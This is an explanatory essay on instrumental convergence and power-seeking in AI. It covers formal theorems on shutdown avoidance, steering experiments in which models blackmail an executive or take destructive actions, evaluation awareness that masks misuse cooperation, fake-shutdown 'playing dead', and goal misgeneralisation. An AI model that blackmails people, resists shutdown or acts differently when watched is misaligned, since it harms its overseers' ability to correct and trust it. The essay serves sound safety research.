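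Anthropic also cut off recordings of real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let the model continue while steering its activations. Vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. Vectors for frustration, paranoia or careful thinking made them less likely.

The researchers also examined whether the model behaves well because it recognises when it is being tested. They subtracted vectors for being tested, being monitored and acting differently when observed. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but self-preservation and power-seeking changed little. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a similar intervention on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%, so ordinary tests may have understated how readily that model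 misbehaves. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported that awareness of being evaluated had so far shown only modest effects on the behaviour of the newer Claude Sonnet 5.

### Controls, and a blackmail test that needed them

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* shows how easily a steering experiment can mislead. In its version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs. The experimenter built a "desperate versus calm" direction from 20 pairs of sentences and steered the model along it at layer 16.

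| Push | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering towards desperation reduced blackmail only because it made the model write nonsense, which can't contain a threat. Removing a direction that distinguished runs with blackmail from runs without it reduced blackmail to 0%, but every output was gibberish. It is therefore useful to report the blackmail rate among coherent runs as well as the overall rate. At strength 1, steering towards desperation raised the overall rate by the equivalent of only two or three runs out of 15 to 20. But if none of the incoherent runs contained blackmail, all the coherent ones did.

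Steering experiments need random pushes of equal size as controls, because any large push can disrupt a model. In an early version of the experiment, subtracting the blackmail direction reduced blackmail, but a random push of the same size reduced it just as much. The test with the calm vector at strength 2 passes this check, because the random pushes destroyed all coherence and the calm one did not. But the experiment had no random push at strength 1, where the calm result is cleanest. Random pushes that make the model incoherent also can't show how an irrelevant but harmless push would affect its choices. Anthropic's controls are better suited to this because the researchers made them from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving, so the controls differ from the vectors under test only in meaning.

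An experimenter should also try several steering strengths in both directions. In some of Anthropic's tests, moderate steering increased misbehaviour and stronger steering led to refusal, so testing a single strength could have supported either conclusion. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* recommends reporting how the effect changes with strength. Strength also mattered in the Llama experiment, where restarts were most common just below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering produced repetitive text.

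A direction may also have different effects in different tasks. Steering towards calm reduced blackmail in Gemma, but steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely in Mythos Preview. The models differ, and the behaviours may also arise in different ways. Mythos Preview tended to take destructive actions without reasoning first, whereas Gemma's choice to blackmail became readable only near the end of its reasoning.

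A test of instrumental behaviour also needs a control task in which the subgoal is useless. The blackmail experiment used only one scenario. In a second version, the model could learn that the executive has no say in its replacement, so threatening him would achieve nothing. For Mythos Preview, the user could say that the change needs no signature. The experimenter would then run both versions of each scenario with and without steering.

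Suppose an agent searches for credentials in 60% of runs where it needs them and 5% of runs where it doesn't. If steering changes these rates to 40% and 3%, the agent searches less, but still mainly when searching helps. If the rates become 60% and 55%, the agent searches as often as before when it needs credentials, but its searching no longer depends much on whether it helps.

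## Varying the goal or the environment and solving again

To study whether agents with different goals would behave the same way, researchers solve for the optimal policy under many reward functions or environments instead of testing a trained agent. They then check what kind of action each policy takes. The result is a proportion, such as the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal. An experiment on one model might establish that it searches for credentials only when it needs them, but would not show whether agents with other goals would search for them too.

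### Two ranges in Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual wording, in which certain means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". If he is right, we can predict something about an agent without knowing its final goals. He expects such predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise which means are useful.

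An action can be useful across a wide range of goals but not a wide range of environments, or the reverse. Filing a tax return, one of Bostrom's examples, helps people with almost any goals, because failing to file leads to trouble that gets in the way of those goals. But it helps only in societies that collect taxes that way. An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay has reason to go there from almost anywhere, but few agents with other goals do.

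Bostrom's discussion of goal preservation also depends on the range of situations considered. An agent usually has reason to keep its present goals, because it will do more to achieve them later if it still has them. But if other agents can inspect its goals and won't deal with anyone they can't trust, it may do better by adopting a new final goal of keeping its promises.

### Three final states

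Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the range of goals precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a later version of the paper with the airport example. They kept the environment fixed, drew the reward function at random from a distribution, and calculated each action's optimality probability, which is the chance that it is the best action in a given state.

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Going left takes it to a state L, where it stays for ever. Going right takes it to a junction J, where it chooses between two more final states, A and B. Each state's reward R is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The discount rate γ is close to 1, so the reward the agent collects for ever in its final state outweighs anything it collects on the way. The best policy is therefore to go to whichever of L, A and B has the highest reward.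 Each is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

Now remove B and solve again. The agent chooses between L and A, and the probability that right is optimal falls to 1/2.

Varying the goal in a fixed environment gives the figure of 2/3, and changing the environment then lowers it to 1/2. Neither figure alone covers Bostrom's wide range of situations. To show that going right is useful across that range, someone would have to compute its optimality probability in many environments and find that it usually stays high.

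The discount rate matters too. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, right is better than left when

(1 − γ)R(J) + γ max(R(A), R(B)) > R(L)

The probability that R(L) is below x is x, so the probability that right is optimal is the average of the left-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6. This is 1/2 when the agent cares only about the next step (γ = 0) and about 0.58 at γ = 0.5, and it approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 1. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* presents the same structure as a choice between eating candy now and waiting to choose later between chocolate and a hug.

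To apply the method to the corridor with the key, suppose that moving has no penalty, opening the chest no longer ends the run, and each of the seven cells has a random reward. An agent that gives future rewards enough weight should go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there. If the door is locked, the agent should start by going left when the best cell is 1 or 2, and also when it is 6 or 7, because it needs the key to get through the door. Going left is therefore optimal with probability 4/7. If the door is open, the probability is 2/7.

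These figures change if the reward can also depend on whether the agent has the key. Turner and colleagues give each state its own reward, and standing in cell 4 with the key is a different state from standing there without it. Counted this way, the agent can end up in 11 states when the door is locked, and 8 of them require going left first. When the door is open, 8 of 13 do. Fetching the key then looks useful more often than not even when there is nothing to unlock, because the random rewards can make having the key valuable in itself. So a high optimality probability doesn't by itself show that an action is instrumental.

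### POWER

Everyday talk of power often refers to someone's ability to achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues define a quantity to match, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would earn from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

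With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, POWER is 1/2 at L, where the agent has no choices left. It is 2/3 at J, the average of the better of two draws, and 3/4 at the fork, the average of the best of three. It is a coincidence that POWER at J equals the optimality probability of going right. If high rewards were more common, so that the probability of a reward below x was x², POWER at J would be 4/5, but the optimality probability would still be 2/3.

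An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to states with more POWER. This definition applies to single steps, so a policy can gain POWER at one step and lose it at the next. Most optimal policies do give up POWER, because an agent that always kept all its options open would never settle in its highest-reward state.

### The symmetry argument

Independent draws from one distribution are a poor model of the goals people give machines. By 2021 Turner and his co-authors had replaced this assumption with an argument about symmetry. The argument starts with any three rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, assigned to the final states of the fork in every possible way.

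| Reward at L | Reward at A | Reward at B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going left is best in two of the six cases. In either one, swapping L's reward with A's or B's makes going right best, so each case where left is best corresponds to two where right is best.

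The general theorem concerns two actions, a and b, that are available in the same state of a finite MDP. It has two conditions:

1. The options after a include a copy of the options after b. More exactly, some relabelling that swaps pairs of states turns every pattern of future state visits available after b into one available after a. (Only patterns that are uniquely best for some reward function count.)
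2. From that state, the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and b only by taking a or b.

Then, at every discount rate, *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b* for most distributions over reward functions. "Most" here means that, among the versions of any distribution produced by permuting which state gets which reward, at least as many make *a* strictly more likely to be optimal as make *b* strictly more likely. If the rewards are independent draws from a single distribution, permuting them changes nothing, so there is only one version, and *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b* under it.

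The proof works like the table. If b is better than a under some reward function, we can swap the rewards according to the relabelling. The rewards that made b better can then be reached through a, so a is better. The second condition ensures that the swap leaves the value of every other action unchanged. Different reward functions also stay different after the swap, so a can't be favoured in fewer cases than b.

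The fork fails the first condition. An agent that goes left collects L's reward from the next step onwards, whereas one that goes right has to pass through J first, so there is no exact copy. Turner and colleagues' main result covers such cases for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards on the way then make no difference, and only long-run patterns matter, such as staying in A for ever. If one set of these patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the patterns outside it, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set at least as often as in the other. At the fork, the larger set consists of staying in A and staying in B.

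Shutdown is usually a single final state in such models, so it makes up a very small set. Turner and colleagues apply the result to a small textbook environment in which the agent can stay in any of 11 states, one of which they treat as shutdown. With independent draws and a discount rate close enough to 1, 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding that state. If the agent will be shut down unless it intervenes, the same 10/11 favour intervening, however complicated that is.

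Changing the environment can undo such a result. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner points out that driving to the airport is no longer the best first step for someone with a private jet that can fly anywhere.

### More power, but less often optimal

Turner originally claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misinterpreted one of his results, and he corrected the claim. He later found a counterexample to the original claim, so it could not be proved another way.

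In the counterexample, going up leads to state 2, where the agent stays forever. Going right leads to state 3, then state 4, then a choice of two final states. Going right gives the agent more POWER because going up leaves it no further choices. But if the probability of a reward below x is x², and the discount rate is 0.12, going up is more likely to be optimal. Most draws from this distribution are above its average. The value of going right combines several draws and tends to be closer to the average, so the single draw at state 2 is better slightly more often than not.

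Working through the formula gives a probability of about 51% that up is optimal, not the roughly 91% that Turner and colleagues report. Their figure can't be right because, at this discount rate, state 3 alone accounts for 88% of the value of going right, and its reward comes from the same distribution as state 2's. The counterexample still holds, because any probability above 50% is enough.

In a more striking case from the same paper, the move that leads to more POWER is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, even with uniform rewards and a patient agent. The agent can enter a chain of three places, A, B and C, at either A or B. It can then stay where it is or move one way along the chain, from A to B and from B to C. Entering at A gives POWER of 3/4 because all three places remain available, while entering at B gives 2/3. But if B or C is the best place, entering at B gets the agent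 there sooner, so entering at A is optimal only when A is the best. The theorems do not apply to this case, because the agent can reach B and C by either move.

### From optimal policies to training processes

Optimal policies may also depend on options that a real agent would never find. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would lead a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this gives them the power to win. They describe an environment in which one route leads to more final states than another, but only a handful of an astronomically large number of actions reach the extra states. The first route gives an optimal agent more POWER, even though an agent that has to learn by trial and error has more options on the second.

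*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a choice with some probability. In its main example, Pac-Man dies if he goes left into a ghost but can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the two fruits.

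A procedure is retargetable from A to B if permuting its parameters can turn every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different permutations do this, never give the same result from two starting points, and always produce settings the procedure accepts, then among the permuted versions of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof again works by counting, because each setting that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B.

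A procedure that always picks the best outcome meets the condition, and one that always picks death doesn't. A procedure that accepts a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only for 1 would also be retargetable, although the number is hardly a goal. Turner and Tadepalli show that some learning methods qualify too. One is a simple algorithm that tries moves, estimates their rewards and then chooses the best. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. For every reward function that leads the algorithm to learn "down", at least four permuted versions of it lead the algorithm to learn another move.

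To predict whether a retargetable procedure will tend to survive, we need to know which kind of outcome it can be retargeted across, as well as which set of outcomes is larger. Suppose an agent has five possible first moves, and all of them except down are fatal. A procedure that is retargetable across first moves will tend to choose one of the other four and die. A procedure that is retargetable across the rooms it could later reach will tend to choose down and live.

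A procedure that chooses at random also counts as retargetable. It is more likely to pick a fruit than the ghost simply because there are two fruits, and it pursues no goal. The theorem therefore explains why many procedures would choose from the larger set, but it doesn't show that they do so as a means to a goal.

Turner and Tadepalli also stress that retargetability is a property of the training process, whereas power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. They speculate, plausibly, that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can train agents for many tasks. For large-scale training, the hard part is showing that the retargetability condition holds, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

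### Turner's verdict

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The post treats reward as the thing the agent tries to maximise, whereas Turner had come to think of it mainly as a signal that changes the network during training, with no guarantee that the resulting agent cares about reward.

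The theorems remain true, but on this view counting reward functions is not a way to count the agents that training would produce. The note recommends the work on retargetability as more realistic. That work does not assume that agents maximise reward, but it relies on the unproven condition on training.

### From what would help to what agents will do

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a realistic version would leave a gap. He separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe require a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue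 power to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity.

He raises three objections to using the theorems for this purpose. The first is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resisting shutdown would make an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they offer little argument for this.

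Next, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, which seems to make the danger easy to fix. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

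This objection seems right about the counting, and the corridor has the same problem, since treating each cell as two states changed the answer. Allowing any distribution over rewards helps less than it might appear to. The theorem covers a distribution that gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward, but it counts every permuted version equally, however implausible, and most of these versions scatter that reward among unrelated states.

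Thorstad's remaining objection is that permuted goals tell us little about an agent's actual ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most permutations of his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, an agent trained in reasonably well-chosen environments may reliably prefer shutdown to harming people, even if it would not under most permutations of its values.

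Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that a distribution tailored for the purpose could make almost any action likely to be optimal. But they suspected that power-seeking would also be optimal for the goals people care about, such as cleaning rooms, making coffee and creating a vaccine, none of which a deactivated agent can do. They also suspected that rewards that reliably discourage power-seeking would be hard to design.

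Even without permutations, the examples make survival look useful for realistic goals. But they don't address the point about the bank, since an agent that wants to make coffee may also want to obey the person who switches it off. We need empirical evidence to learn how often training produces agents with such restraints, because we can't work it out by counting reward functions.

### When convergence predicts behaviour

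Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. It responds partly to an earlier form of the critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about goals and environments. Tarsney replaces MDPs with finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. An agent's options at any point are the lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility under a random utility function. Every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

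Tarsney then compares several meanings of "more power" and asks how strongly each predicts the choice between two positions.

| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
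| Lotteries that extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney concedes that his easier results are elementary but thinks they still matter, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take risks to gain power. The results also apply roughly to survival, since a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had not survived, and it would have other lotteries to choose from as well. Free information works similarly, since the agent can always ignore it.

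But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then perhaps none of these rankings applies. Tarsney proves that his assumptions about random goals are not enough on their own to rank all positions. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

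An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers to make the good one more likely, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't tell which position random agents are more likely to choose without knowing whether they tend to value most outcomes highly or only a few.

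Convergence is therefore most predictive when some option offers nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would want such power, unless getting it requires giving up too much or the agent's prospects are already very good. Tarsney thinks the thesis may have little predictive value for agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing more of it is risky.

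He leaves open whether real agents' goals will resemble random ones, and he doesn't assume that gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. This is possible only because none of them would insist on a different topping. Agents with conflicting goals would usually have to compete for control.

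## Putting the same trained agent in a changed environment

An experimenter can also keep the trained policy and change the environment, for example by taking the agent that learned in mazes with red doors and testing it in mazes with blue doors. Neither definition of robustness covers this case. Most deployed systems are in this situation, though, because developers can't train a system on every situation it will encounter.

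An agent can fail in a changed environment by losing its skills, as the Amidar agents did when they stood still on unfamiliar boards. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than its training goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They called the problem "objective robustness failure" in a 2021 version of the paper, before adopting the name Rohin Shah had proposed.

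They also suggested a formal way to tell the two failures apart. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that responds in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. If the agent earns little reward but goal pursuit explains its path better, it has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the method gave goal pursuit a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led to the goal's old location, and 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments. In their main experiments, they inferred each agent's goal from its behaviour.

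### Collecting keys that open nothing

One of these experiments, Keys and Chests, comes close to directly testing whether a means has become an end. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. Matthew Barnett had suggested the environment in 2019.

During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held, and kept trying until the episode ended, with chests still unopened.

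This is like fetching the key in the corridor when the door is open. The test is fair in that the agent could see the keys and chests. But it had never been in a maze with spare keys, so its training had given it no reason to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. It could have learned to fetch any key in sight without representing what keys are for.

Each maze was newly generated, so the agent had to find its way to the keys rather than replay stored routes. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn than the intended one because keys gave the agent something to aim for more often. Ngo had predicted this outcome, in which training favours agents that pursue a useful thing for its own sake. The chests still mattered, but the number of chests left no longer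 limited how many keys the agent collected.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally kept running right, which had been the way to get the coin in training, and ran past it to the end of the level. They avoided obstacles as skilfully as before.

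The 100,000 levels varied a great deal in layout, but the coin was always at the end. When the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more variation reduced the failures further. As a baseline, they calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than this, so they were not completely indifferent to it.

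The training algorithm also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the policy was heading for the same place, the researchers made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through, moving past the position where the critic's estimates were highest. Inferring the policy's goal from the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer.

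Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE also collected the moved coin. But that agent kept learning in the changed levels, without information about reward, so its policy changed.

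All of these agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game. The results show that goal misgeneralisation can happen with a correct reward function, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in current systems.

### How much variety training needs

The 2% figure does not carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Keys and Chests as a grid world, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so the test levels do not offer less reward. The researchers then mixed levels of the test kind into training. With the ordinary training method, agents kept misgeneralising until about 10% of training levels were of the test kind, both in this task and in a maze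 where the cheese was usually in a corner. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to stop the misgeneralisation.

Training may not correct an agent that pursues an unintended goal if that goal rarely conflicts with the intended one. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the unintended goal perfectly loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of those levels and none in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at this agent when α ≤ ε. This shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is.

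The proposed remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of optimal on every mixture of the available levels.

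Real training methods have to find the high-regret levels and measure the regret. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, their most flexible method worked in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. When they estimated the best achievable reward from the agent's own past scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. With so few chests, the agent seldom scored high by chance, so the estimate was too low to show how much better it could have done.

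The order of training matters as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of them then went through a second stage of training, usually with a different object. The researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and looked for scores such that

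P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even in choices that training had never rewarded.

Agents were still drawn to features of the first object after the second stage, even when those features no longer had anything to do with reward. This makes it plausible that an agent that learned early to collect keys would keep collecting them after they stopped being useful. The experiment does not show that such a subgoal would persist, though, because its objects were final goals.

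Predicting which feature an agent will rely on is harder. Shape generally mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's agents. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Goals that training leaves open

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end behave alike, so training can't distinguish between them. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, base an argument about shutdown on this ambiguity. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. They assume that the agent has learned one of these functions at random and acts optimally for it in a new situation.

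The new situation offers a choice between shutting down and carrying on. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose shutdown is best under some goal in the set. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it could collect the reward of a state it can keep returning to again and again.
2. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutdown can be best only if its reward is higher than that of every such state.
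3. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward of one of these states. Carrying on is now best. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal is taken to be compatible with training too.
4. If there are n states it can keep returning to, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that favour carrying on.

Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training favour avoiding shutdown. If the agent could stay in any of three rooms, this is at least three-quarters of those goals. This result applies Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem to goals compatible with training, whereas the earlier results counted goals regardless of training.

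Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other things, a finite environment, an agent that gives future rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones, and no negative rewards. They exclude negative rewards because an agent that receives one at every step may prefer to shut down. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Step 3 also requires an assumption they do not list, that the agent couldn't have reached any of the new states during training. If it could have reached one but didn't, giving that state a high reward might make its training behaviour suboptimal, and the new goal would no longer belong to the set.

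The argument depends mainly on choosing the goal at random. This assumes that training gives no information about how the agent will value anything it has not yet met, so that any reward can be swapped with any other. The experiments suggest that training does give such information, since Brown and Young's agents valued new objects according to their resemblance to old ones, and the CoinRun agents kept running right. An agent that has often accepted shutdown in training might likewise accept it in a new building, or it might have learned something that leads it to resist. We can't determine which by counting compatible goals, for the same reason that Thorstad gave against counting permuted ones. But the argument establishes that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out resistance later.

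### Small changes that preserve shutdown

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, start with an environment in which good policies lead to shutdown and ask how much the environment can change before good policies no longer do. Some states, such as being switched off, count as safe, and an agent that enters one can never leave the set of safe states. A policy is within ε of optimal if, from every state, its expected reward is less than ε below the best possible.

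The theorem applies when every policy within ε of optimal in the original environment reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Then, in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal does so in at most N + 1 steps on average, provided the new environment has no unsafe state nearly indistinguishable from a safe one. The values ε/2 and N + 1 are chosen for convenience, and can be made as close to ε and N as one likes by requiring the environments to be more similar.

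To measure similarity, Gunter and colleagues use a distance between a state s in one environment and a state t in the other:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [c₁ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + c₂ W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a))]

The weights c₁ and c₂ add up to 1. The first term compares the rewards for taking action a in the two states, and the second compares the probabilities of each next state. W is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where moving probability between two states takes more work the greater the distance d between them. Because d is defined in terms of itself, two states are close only if everything that can follow from them is similar too. The distance between two environments is the largest distance from any state in either environment to its nearest counterpart in the other.

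The condition about nearly indistinguishable states excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Imagine a state that looks like shutdown, except that at each step the agent can take an action with a one-in-1,000 chance of waking up and a reward of 0.001. With rewards between 0 and 1, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.9, its distance x from real shutdown satisfies

x ≤ 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × (0.999x + 0.001)

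which gives x of at most about 0.01. A smaller chance of waking and a smaller reward bring the state as close to shutdown as one likes. Yet an agent there is only waiting, for 1,000 steps on average in this example, and then carries on.

In the formal counterexample, every transition that used to lead to shutdown leads to a fake shutdown state instead. The new environment is very close to the old one, but near-optimal policies never reach a safe state. Gunter and colleagues describe this as deceptive behaviour and compare it to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. But the agent never chooses fake shutdown over real shutdown, because the modified environment has no route to real shutdown. The example proves that the theorem needs its condition, but it doesn't show that agents would tend to pretend to shut down.

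The theorem applies only to policies that are near-optimal in the new environment, so a frozen policy qualifies only if it still earns nearly the best possible reward there. The CoinRun agent does not, and Gunter and colleagues say that this model does not avoid goal misgeneralisation. They also warn that the permitted change may be extremely small. An agent that eventually reaches a safe state may still be unsafe before then. For example, an environment that shuts the agent down with probability 1/1,000 at every step meets the definition with N = 1,000, even if the agent resists shutdown whenever it can.

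Their other result does concern a fixed policy, such as a language model. The states are the model's activations for possible inputs and facts about the world that are unavailable to the model, and the actions are the tokens it can output. The policy must be smooth, meaning that a small change in the activations causes only a limited change in the token probabilities. Safety is now the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state.

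Gunter and colleagues prove that a small enough change can't suddenly reduce this probability, though it can suddenly increase it. The change may affect the inputs, as when a user words a query slightly differently, or what happens after each token. For small changes, the loss of safety is less than the size of the change multiplied by

k/(1 − λ) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)]

where k is the number of safe states. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among the other states from which the agent can still reach safety. Roughly, it is high if the agent tends to linger in those states. With one safe state and λ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100 × 101 = 10,100, so a change of size 0.00001 could cost up to about ten percentage points. The measure of size also multiplies the movement of the activations by the number of states, which is enormous for a language model.

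The guarantee is therefore very weak in practice, and it gets weaker as models improve. If a model is better at telling tests from real use, its activations will differ more between the two settings, so the settings will be further apart by this measure. Developers could at least measure that difference directly.

### What success in many settings requires

These results concern whether behaviour survives a change, but researchers have also studied what an agent must have learned if it does well after many changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model, one that represents which variables affect which others and how strongly.

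The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella before it knows the weather, and an umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 1/2. The experimenter announces that rain will be forced with probability p and that otherwise the weather will be left alone. If the natural chance of rain is r, the total chance is p + (1 − p)r. If an optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella when p reaches 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8r = 1/2, so r = 0.375. The experimenter can work out how other variables affect the rain by mixing changes to them in the same way.

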